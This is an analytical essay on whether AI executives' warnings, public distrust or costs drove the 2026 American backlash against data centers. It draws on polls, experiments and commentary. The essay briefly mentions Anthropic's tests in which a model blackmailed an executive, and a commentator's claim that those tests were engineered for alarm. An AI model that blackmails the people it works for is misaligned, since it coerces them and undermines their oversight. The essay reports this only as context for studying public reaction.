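Annenberg's survey suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition to data centers. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, but the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at 68%. People who already disliked AI may still have learned only that spring that they could do something about it by opposing a data center.

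Annenberg also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. This suggests that attitudes to AI are not the main cause of the opposition, though they may be one of several.

Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll lived near a data center, but this probably doesn't support Baker's claim. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) interprets the figure as a sign that data centers stand in for anger at an AI future that people don't want. The main-cause version of Baker's claim does predict strong opposition far from any construction site, but worry about electricity bills would also produce it, because a data center can raise the price of power for customers a hundred miles away.

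In Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) calls the fear of losing one's job "a primary anxiety" behind the opposition, but only 12% of the data center opponents Gallup polled mentioned it. Newton may be right that this fear makes people readier to believe the worst about a data center, and that would be the most plausible way Amodei's warnings could have added to local opposition.

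### Did a book cause the fear about water?

Before Baker blamed Amodei, the speakers on the podcast had blamed other things for the opposition to data centers. To the extent that they were right, less of that opposition can be attributed to Amodei.

The book with the mistake about water is almost certainly *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000. Her figure for the town was about 1,000 times too low because of a confusion between litres and cubic metres, an error she later acknowledged. Shortform's summary of the podcast wrongly gives the factor as 100,000. With the units corrected, the data center could have used roughly as much water as all the town's residents together.

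The speakers had a point about water in general. Platformer agrees that complaints about it "have often been overstated". Fortune (2026) cites a projection that by 2030 AI could use as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home, or about 2% to 3% of the population. Correcting people's beliefs also seems to matter. According to Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), net support rose by 31 points when pollsters told voters that modern data centers recycle water, although the voters heard no opposing argument.

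But the book can't explain much of the backlash. It came out in May 2025, and voters were still evenly split three months later. Most of the rise in opposition came after critics had exposed the mistake. National averages are also a poor guide to conditions in a dry county. Independence County's officials were worried about their own water supply, and a book about Chile has no bearing on whether they were right.

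### Do data centers lower electricity prices?

The speakers also said that data centers make electricity cheaper. Few Americans believe this. In January 2026, 38% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought they were mostly good, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that opinion had become more negative by September.

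A data center can lower other customers' electricity bills, because much of a bill pays for poles, wires and power stations that cost the same however much power people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to about 9.1 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year on new lines and plants, and spreads that over all its customers, the fixed cost rises to about 10.9 cents. In this example, other customers gain only if the new equipment costs less than $100 million a year or the data center pays for it.

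Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in the states where demand grew most. But many utilities still had spare capacity in those years. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. Its independent monitor calculated that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26, and PJM's utilities pass that cost on to households. A resident quoted by Fortune said that when a developer needs new infrastructure, the cost goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility".

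The speakers' claim was true in some places and some years. According to Fortune, data centers used about 4.4% of American electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028. At that pace, spare capacity will run out, and the claim will become less true unless regulators make the companies pay for what they need.

The podcast's speakers used Ellendale, a North Dakota town of about 1,100 people, as an example of how a data center can help a community. They said that the very large one Applied Digital built there had revived the town. Ellendale is a favorable case. The area had more wind power than its transmission lines could carry away, and the local utility says that serving the data center saves its other customers money. A few hundred construction workers and a large new taxpayer also make a big difference to a town that size.

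It may be a poor guide to Ohio or Virginia, where power is scarcer and a data center's taxes are a smaller part of a county's budget. Most of the jobs also end when construction is finished.

### Is China behind the opposition?

In the spring of 2026, Baker had already told the *All-In* hosts that it was starting to seem as if "there might be a CCP-funded campaign" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party), according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. He made the accusation outright on August 14, according to Shortform's summary.

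Chinese operators have tried to influence the debate. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts. One group posed as Americans who objected to data centers. Two weeks after Baker's appearance, X said it had found some 200,000 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). A wealthy supporter of the Chinese government also funds fringe left-wing groups in the United States. Masley, who defends data centers and doubts the China theory, concedes that such groups have helped block projects in one or two places, which is Baker's strongest evidence.

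Chinese influence doesn't come near to explaining why a majority of the country opposes data centers. Walker notes that the two networks OpenAI found failed to catch on. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both need data centers and would have every reason to publicize a successful Chinese campaign, so finding so little suggests there wasn't one. After President Trump said that "a lot of people" called the opposition "a China PR thing", Tuquero (2026) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?* and judged it exaggerated. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success." Even Sam Lyman, who wrote a report on Chinese influence for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, has acknowledged that there is "an organic opposition to data centers", according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

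Some accusations of foreign influence were made without evidence. Hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a 40,000-acre data center project backed by the television investor Kevin O'Leary. He said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for the Chinese government, but later said he had none. He now faces a defamation suit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

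According to Walker, the suspected Chinese accounts posted about the strain on the grid, rising utility prices and data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. They seem to have preferred these complaints to clips of Amodei's warnings, though many such clips were available.

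## Did the warnings cause the hostility, or did distrust?

Warnings about AI make people think worse of it, but researchers have measured only a modest effect. American concern about AI hardly rose in the period when Amodei gave his best-known warnings. Distrust of AI companies is as widespread as Amodei said, but Americans distrusted large institutions long before they turned against AI, so distrust can't explain the timing by itself either. Warnings and distrust probably work together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

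### Amodei's explanation

In his August post, Amodei accepted that the public has a negative view of AI, and blamed "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the public distrusts business, government and technology firms, and suspects these institutions of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He traced this suspicion back decades and thought AI was only its latest target.

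Advertising therefore won't help, since suspicious people will see a cheerful campaign as another trick. Some people had urged Anthropic to run "a glitzy marketing campaign", but Amodei rejected the idea. He thought that curing cancer, rather than promising to, would win back trust. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He called this failure "totally on us" and told his critics to complain about it instead of his messaging.

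He ended by defending his candor. Ma quotes him as saying that honesty about risk is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" the alternative for a company's credibility, because people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. If people already sense the danger, pointing it out adds little to their fear, which counts against Baker's argument.

Even if Amodei is right that distrust caused the hostility, his remedy might not work. The public might still distrust AI companies after a cure for cancer.

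### When did Americans turn against AI?

Our World in Data points out that few pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend. The most useful series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table lists the answers beside some of the best-known warnings.

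| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Warnings since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | Hinton leaves Google; AI scientists and chief executives sign a statement on extinction |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs |
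| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Amodei's 25% estimate; *The Adolescence of Technology* |

Nearly all the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. Both warnings in that row date from May 2023, which fits the general idea that warnings frighten people. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey began, so most Americans also first saw what AI could do during those eight months. Pew did not ask the question in between, so nobody can tell from this series whether concern rose before or after the warnings.

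Even if the warnings caused the whole jump, Amodei's part in it was small. He was one of many people who signed the statement on extinction, and Anthropic had only introduced Claude that March and was far less famous than OpenAI.

Amodei's own best-known warnings came later, and concern barely moved. It was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026, a change smaller than the 1.8-point margin of error that Pew Research Center (2026) gives for the latest survey. A supporter of Baker could reply that concern would have fallen without the warnings, as people got used to AI and found it useful. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited did fall, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

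The opposite happened among young adults, and this is the best evidence for Baker in the series. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults. Amodei's forecast was about entry-level office jobs, so young people had the most reason to think it applied to them.

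They may also have been reacting to the job market. According to Platformer, a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson analyzed payroll data on 4.6 million workers and found that employment was shrinking by 3.8% a year among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Graduates who can't find a first job have reason to worry even without a chief executive's forecast, although the forecast may lead them to blame AI.

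Opinion on data centers changed on a different schedule. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all date the change to February and March 2026. Before then, Americans were split about evenly three ways, and afterwards a majority opposed data centers. Amodei's January essay had appeared only weeks earlier, so the order of events fits Baker's argument.

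But his argument also requires that people became more afraid of AI before they turned against data centers, and the polls don't show that. Pew found almost the same level of concern about AI in June 2026 as a year earlier, though the essay appeared and opinion on data centers changed in between. Annenberg's surveys also found that opposition to local data centers rose while fear of AI stayed level. If the essay did turn people against data centers, it probably did so by directing their existing worries about AI toward them.

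### What does a warning do to the people who hear it?

Unlike polls, experiments can show what people would have thought without the warnings, at least in the short term. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Another read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

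The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stay the same.

Baker's argument depends on fear spreading from extinction to AI in general. The evidence for this is weaker, and none of the studies' questions was about data centers. The same headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, but the smaller figure was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the second study, the headlines appeared to lower people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be. In the third, they had no clear effect on those ratings.

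A newer experiment used much stronger material. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change anybody's views in a single session, they also gave 97 Americans a seven- or eight-page "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's own report on its blackmail tests. This is about as close as any experiment has come to testing the effect of Anthropic's warnings.

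The readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculate that their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed people's views as if it hadn't. That number shows how confident the researchers can be that views changed, not how much they changed. The researchers asked their questions right after the reading, so the effect may have worn off by the following week. They also compared each reader's answers before and after, but had no comparison group of similar people who had read nothing, so some readers may have noticed what the packet was about and answered accordingly.

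The packet also made readers less confident that anyone can test AI systems for safety. That should worry Amodei more than Baker, because testing is the remedy Amodei wants. Someone who has just read that a model blackmailed an executive may conclude that no test would catch the next such case. Readers' views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed.

Campaigners have a further reason not to rely on warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to mobilize the public about AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. This suggests that the advertisements Baker predicted would probably work better if they used Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs.

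### How many people had heard the warnings?

Many Americans apparently hadn't heard the experts' worst fears when Baker wrote his post, and a warning can only affect people who hear it. Three weeks later, on September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as "millions discovered" that leading researchers routinely calculate such odds. Amodei had given his own 25% estimate a year earlier, but millions of people seem to have missed it.

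The audiences for these warnings differed enormously. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon's post had 142 million views within days, according to VandeHei and Allen. (Views aren't people. The same person can see a post several times, and many of those who saw these posts live outside the United States.)

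Coxon said little that others hadn't already said, so Baker may have cause and effect reversed. A public that already dislikes AI will pass on a frightening post about it. VandeHei and Allen write that the AI laboratories were worried about the public's dislike of AI and data centers before Coxon posted anything. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it starts more easily in an audience already inclined to believe the warning. So hostility can enlarge the audience for a warning, and the warning can then add to the hostility.

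Many people who had not followed the experts also believed in the danger. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Amodei had not yet published his January essay, and films had depicted murderous machines for decades.

However, poll answers depend heavily on the question asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, in which only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Questions about "concern" are especially hard to interpret, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be concerned about it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* made a similar complaint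 about an earlier YouGov poll.

Jain's other finding, that only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, matters more for Baker's argument. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. People who expect a catastrophe but rank it below other issues probably don't attend zoning meetings to prevent it.

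### How much could the warnings explain?

A rough calculation can illustrate how large the effect could be, though the result depends on generous assumptions. The rise in concern should equal the share of people who heard a warning multiplied by the increase in concern among those who heard it.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. We can use that figure for the share, though it is probably too high for any earlier date.

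For the increase, take the largest effect that Hoes and Gilardi found, 0.28 on a five-point scale. Pew counts how many people cross one particular line, into being more concerned than excited. A five-point scale has four lines between neighboring answers, and the increases in the share of people above each line have to add up to 0.28. If the increase is the same at every line, 7% more people end up above each one. The warnings would then raise concern by

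0.69 × 7 = 4.8 percentage points.

Pew's measure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, so on these assumptions warnings from everyone combined would explain about a third of the jump. This result depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread. If everyone who moved crossed the same threshold, the increase would be 0.69 × 28, or about 19 points, more than the whole jump. If we use the smaller effect on immediate harms, 0.12, the estimate falls to about 2 points.

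To apply this estimate to Baker's claim, suppose also that a third of the warnings Americans heard came from Amodei, and that everyone the warnings made more concerned also turned against having a data center nearby. Amodei would then have added 1.6 percentage points to the opposition. Annenberg found that opposition rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026 alone, so he would account for about an eighth of that rise even if all his warnings had taken effect in those few months. That is too little to be the main cause, but 1.6% of American adults is more than four million people, enough to matter in places where the vote is close.

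The true effect could be larger than the one measured in these experiments. People hear warnings repeatedly for years, while the participants read a few pages once. By 2024 many participants had probably heard such warnings already, so another one would change their views less. People may also take a warning more seriously from someone who runs an AI company than from an anonymous headline. But the true effect could also be smaller, because people in an experiment have to pay more attention than people scrolling past a clip.

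Polls from September 2026 offer a check on the calculation. The most widely seen warning yet had just come out, and Altman and Musk had joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The September poll has a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. If it was real, it was small, in line with the calculation. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

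Fear of extinction itself may have grown more. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans in a mid-September poll feared AI could end humanity. That is ten points above the October 2025 figure, though the two polls may not have asked the same question. A real increase would match Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings of catastrophe mainly make people believe in catastrophe and affect their other views of AI much less.

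### Is distrust a better explanation?

Amodei is right that people don't trust his industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3% had a lot. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans fear AI will take their jobs and then their thoughts*. So people distrusted AI companies before Amodei's January essay and before opinion turned against data centers.

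People also seem to be more afraid of other people than of machines. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing it by themselves. When YouGov asked about technology in general in March, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). A distrustful person expects surveillance and lost privacy from governments and companies.

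Amodei's explanation has a timing problem. In 1958 about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time, and by 2024 only about a fifth did. Most of that fall happened in the 1960s and 1970s. Americans were already distrustful in 2021, when only 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. Distrust that stayed much the same can't by itself explain why opinion changed so much in 2023, or why people turned against data centers in early 2026.

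Trust in government may affect views of AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the two were almost level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, and Trump had returned to office that January. The change in who was in charge of AI policy may have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats, but this is only a guess, and many other things changed that year.

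Better evidence would show that the people who distrust companies are the same people who dislike AI, and that their distrust came first. Percentages for the whole public can't show that. Some people may distrust AI companies because they heard a chief executive warn that his product could be catastrophic and then watched him keep building it. Quinnipiac's 74% would include them, but Amodei would have helped create their distrust.

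### Does honesty cost anything?

The one survey that compares Amodei with his rivals gives little support to his claim about credibility. In August 2026, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 said they didn't trust him to act responsibly with AI, while about 70% distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg (The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026)). Two years of candor had not made young people trust him more than the others. But the gap is small, and some respondents who said they didn't trust him may barely have known who he was. Altman has also warned about AI, so the survey doesn't cleanly compare a candid executive with an optimistic one. At most, it suggests that young people distrust AI executives whatever they say, which is roughly Amodei's point about the public.

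Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, gives a reason to think that candor can hurt. Airlines learned that a company that talks about its own safety reminds customers of crashes and does worse than one that says nothing. Amodei's warnings could plausibly do damage in the same way, even when he is describing precautions. But airlines can keep quiet because a government agency certifies their planes and investigators publish the cause of every serious accident, so passengers don't have to take the airline's word. Nobody does the same for AI. Amodei wants somebody to, and he would find it harder to explain why if he stopped talking about the risks.

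His proposed remedy for the distrust is harder to test, because no AI company has yet cured cancer. But people do want that benefit: curing disease was the most common hope in Anthropic's survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found Americans optimistic about AI's contribution to science, though their pessimism about AI outweighed their optimism. People who hope for a cure can still think a company promising one is trying to fool them.

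Even a real cure might not make them trust AI companies. Drug companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year and saved millions of lives, but American confidence in medical scientists fell afterward. A cure for cancer would be less divisive, since nobody would have to take it to keep a job. But people could still ask who could afford it and why the same company was automating their work. It would also come too late to settle the present disputes over data centers, because a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials.

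### Did the same warnings frighten other countries?

People in other countries can also read Amodei's essays and Coxon's post, so if warnings alone produced hostility, those countries should have become about as hostile as the United States. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

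This counts against a simple version of Baker's claim, in which the warnings alone caused the hostility, but it supports Amodei less than it seems to. To support him, people in the less worried countries would have to trust companies and governments more. The countries also differ in how much of the American debate reaches them, how many data centers they are building, and whether people there expect AI to make them richer. A useful test would be to rank all 25 countries by trust and by news coverage of AI's dangers, and see which ranking better predicts concern.

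### How both causes can be at work

People who trust companies may hear Amodei's warning and be glad that a careful man is in charge, while those who distrust companies may hear an admission that his company is selling a product it knows is dangerous, and get angry. Distrust alone doesn't explain why people would worry about AI rather than banks or drug companies, but a warning can direct that distrust at AI.

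When two causes depend on each other like this, it may be impossible to divide the blame between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people would be hostile to AI in a country with neither distrust nor warnings. Either one alone would raise this to 35%, but both together would raise it to 55%. Removing either one would then lower hostility by 20 points, out of a total increase of 25. Baker could truthfully say that most of the increase would disappear without the warnings, and Amodei could truthfully say the same about distrust.

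If distrust shaped how people heard the warnings, Amodei's explanation doesn't excuse him as completely as he suggests. He knew the public was suspicious, so he could have foreseen how it would hear him. Baker's advice doesn't follow either, because the same audience would also be suspicious of a cheerful message.

Both men also leave out AI's effect on people's budgets. Besides electricity bills, Platformer points to the price of electronics. Data centers are taking most of the world's supply of memory and storage chips, and by the summer of 2026 Apple had raised some MacBook and iPad prices by as much as 25%, while Microsoft was adding $100 to $150 to the price of an Xbox. These costs were new in 2026, so they fit the timing of the data center backlash better than decades of distrust do. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the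 price increases can be checked independently.

Existing polls can't separate these causes, because nearly every potential respondent has heard something alarming about AI, distrusts someone involved in it, and pays an electricity bill. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but people who fear the technology and people who think the companies are lying to them would both give that answer.

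Researchers could investigate this by measuring people's trust in companies, then showing a random half of them one of Amodei's warnings. Some of that half would see it under his name and others under the name of a university scientist with no financial stake in AI. If the warning increased opposition to data centers most among distrustful people, the two causes would work together as described here. If it had the same effect on everybody, Baker's explanation would be sufficient without Amodei's. If it worked only under Amodei's name, people would be reacting more to him and his company than to the danger he describes.

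## How did others receive Baker's criticism?

Baker's post drew plenty of comment, but few people addressed its central claim, that Amodei's warnings had helped opponents of data centers. News outlets mostly covered Amodei's reply. The headlines of Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) and the PYMNTS article are about him and don't mention Baker. Kahn's Fortune column (2026) spent much of its length on whether AI needs a regulator. Those who did discuss the backlash usually offered their own explanations. One of the harshest attacks on Amodei came seven weeks later, mostly for other reasons.

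### *All-In* goes further

The podcast returned to the subject on August 21, a week after Baker's appearance. Baker had written that Amodei was raising risks in good faith, but Sacks now described an organised campaign of fear. According to Shortform, he said that Anthropic had planned the forecast about entry-level jobs for maximum publicity, and that Barack Obama had helped spread it. He also said that Anthropic's blackmail tests used more than 200 prompts designed to produce alarming results, which the company then promoted on *60 Minutes*.

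Sacks also called the jobs forecast unsubstantiated, but its range of years runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. Planning the publicity for a forecast doesn't make it insincere. But if Sacks is right that Amodei's own company arranged the coverage of his gloomiest prediction, Amodei has less reason to complain that social media clips make him sound gloomy.

Sacks had made this accusation before. In November 2025 he appeared on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), which the firm advertised as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. His agreement with Baker therefore adds little independent support.

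The hosts also complained that Amodei had ignored the charge of regulatory capture for 18 months and then answered Baker almost at once. They were wrong that he had ignored the charge, since he published a reply to Sacks in October 2025, a week after Sacks's best-known attack.

The hosts also complained that Anthropic's seven co-founders had given 80% of their shares, potentially worth $1.8 trillion, to an opaque charitable trust that might finance political causes. That figure is far too high, since the co-founders' combined stakes were worth about $200 billion in October, and 80% of that is $160 billion. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic spreads fear for profit. If the co-founders are giving most of their wealth away, personal enrichment is a weaker motive for bending the rules, and the hosts would need to argue that the co-founders want power or influence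 instead.

The hosts came closer than anyone else to supporting Baker with actual cases when they discussed data centers. Calacanis and Palihapitiya talked about executive orders limiting data center construction, issued by Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both championed data centers before. The hosts thought the governors had given in to voters who were frightened by apocalyptic talk about AI and less concerned about water or the electricity grid.

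Yet in the same episode the hosts offered a different explanation for the backlash, that data centers have become symbols of billionaires' wealth. Palihapitiya borrowed an idea from the French thinker René Girard, who argued that societies under strain unite by choosing a scapegoat. In this account, the strain is the cost of living. The hosts said that 63% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, and Friedberg cited a poll in which 53% of conservatives under 40 supported government-run grocery stores.

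If resentment of billionaires caused the backlash, voters might have turned against data centers even if Amodei had talked only about medicine. The hosts thought they had evidence for resentment because the same governors had been willing to approve cryptocurrency mines, which also use enormous amounts of power. But cryptocurrency has made billionaires too. Fear of AI better explains the difference, because cryptocurrency mines don't train AI models, so the example supports Baker more than the hosts noticed. It would support him more strongly if the governors had made both kinds of decision at about the same time, when power was equally scarce.

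Their advice to the industry partly matched Baker's. According to Summify, they held up Zuckerberg as a good spokesman because he offers free tools and promotes job training, and Huang because he says AI will empower workers rather than replace them. But they also wanted technology leaders to build affordable housing and pay for trade schools. Amodei had likewise said that only real benefits would win back trust. Housing can be delivered sooner than a cure for cancer, and people can easily verify that it has been built.

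### Too much talk of doom

Sam Altman agreed with Baker about the tone. In remarks that Transformer published on August 28, he complained that many people building AI had been "saying there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world". The 25% figure is Amodei's, though Amodei gave it as the chance of things going "really, really badly". Altman was talking about the field as a whole, which he thought had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits and how to reduce the harms.

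Altman also complained, as Baker had not, that the same people say they will race ahead anyway because otherwise "those bad guys will do it first". Listeners could find this more alarming than the 25%, and cheerful talk about medicine wouldn't address it. Altman had issued grave warnings himself, and two weeks later he backed Amodei's call to slow down. He evidently saw no conflict between making the industry's message more hopeful and slowing down.

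The writer Tyler Austin Harper agreed with Baker that the message did damage, but he used the point to insult the industry. He wrote on X that its supposed geniuses had failed to foresee that presenting their product as a machine for mass layoffs, or at worst extinction, was "a non-savvy PR move". He takes this failure as a reason to doubt the industry's other claims, presumably including the hopeful ones.

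Gioino made the fullest case for this view on August 25, when she compared Amodei's warnings to old airline advertising. She was answering Amodei's post and didn't mention Baker. By the 1930s, according to research by the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules against any hint of danger in their advertisements. The ads left out mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because each might make a customer think of a crash.

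Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s by running a campaign that insisted it was secure, at a time when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, in effect told Gioino's readers that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to drop the word "safe". Airlines kept the legally required safety briefings, but many turned them into short films and songs.

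The older rules support Gioino's argument better than Pan Am does. Pan Am promised passengers they were safe, and a bomb proved it wrong. That is a good reason for Amodei not to promise that Claude is safe, but he has mostly warned that AI may be unsafe. After a serious accident, an executive who had warned people would probably look better than one who had reassured them.

Gioino's best evidence is an Anthropic television advertisement called *There's hope in hard questions*. It opens on a burning house, then shows facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman wrote that he first took it for satire. Anthropic chose these images and paid to show them to the general public, and nobody took them out of a longer, more balanced essay. They therefore support Baker's complaint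 about the company's message more directly than the jobs forecast does.

Gioino also thinks the warnings worked on a different audience of engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate customers, who hear talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence. The warnings didn't stop customers from buying. Semafor reported 14-fold growth in Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, though the quality of its models probably explains more of that growth. If Gioino is right, Amodei's difficulty is that he can't choose who listens, and a warning that reassures a bank's technology department may also reach someone whose job the bank wants to automate.

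### What has AI done for people so far?

Another group of commentators thought the industry had earned the hostility. Few of them were answering Baker, but their arguments compete with his.

Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that when he read an essay in which Altman proposed an international agency for AI, he imagined the people of the world asking "what benefits?" He thought people's wonder at ChatGPT had turned into anger and organised opposition as the list of problems grew. Amodei conceded much of this in August when he said the industry had not delivered. Kahn, who covers AI, began his column about the dispute by recalling a three-week break in which he had used AI for little more than Google Search summaries. He found it refreshing to see how much of life the technology hadn't changed.

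Abbott blamed the companies in harsher words. A few weeks after he celebrated halting 1,800 projects, he said that data center developers had "dug their own grave". As a governor facing angry voters, he had an obvious motive to blame someone else, and he had courted the industry earlier.

Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer that the worst of the backlash was still to come. He wrote that most people hate data centers even though data centers have little material effect on them, and that jobs matter to people far more. Anthropic was reportedly about to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the amount it would earn if it won every possible customer, exceeded $30 trillion. It based this figure on the paid work that its models might one day do. Jackson considered such figures fanciful, but thought that even a tiny fraction of this one would have serious consequences for employment.

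This complicates Baker's advice, because an office worker could read the $30 trillion that investors see as an opportunity as Amodei's jobs forecast in dollars. Even if Anthropic dropped every warning from its public statements, it could still frighten people by explaining to shareholders how it expects to make money.

Other prominent people would also have kept giving warnings if Amodei had been more cheerful. In late August, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published a long essay saying that "many jobs will disappear forever". He named customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first, and proposed taxing robot labour and reserving some jobs for humans. He urged leaders to act before public trust eroded. Gates is more famous than Amodei, so his forecast would still have made the news.

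### AI safety writers and opponents of data centers

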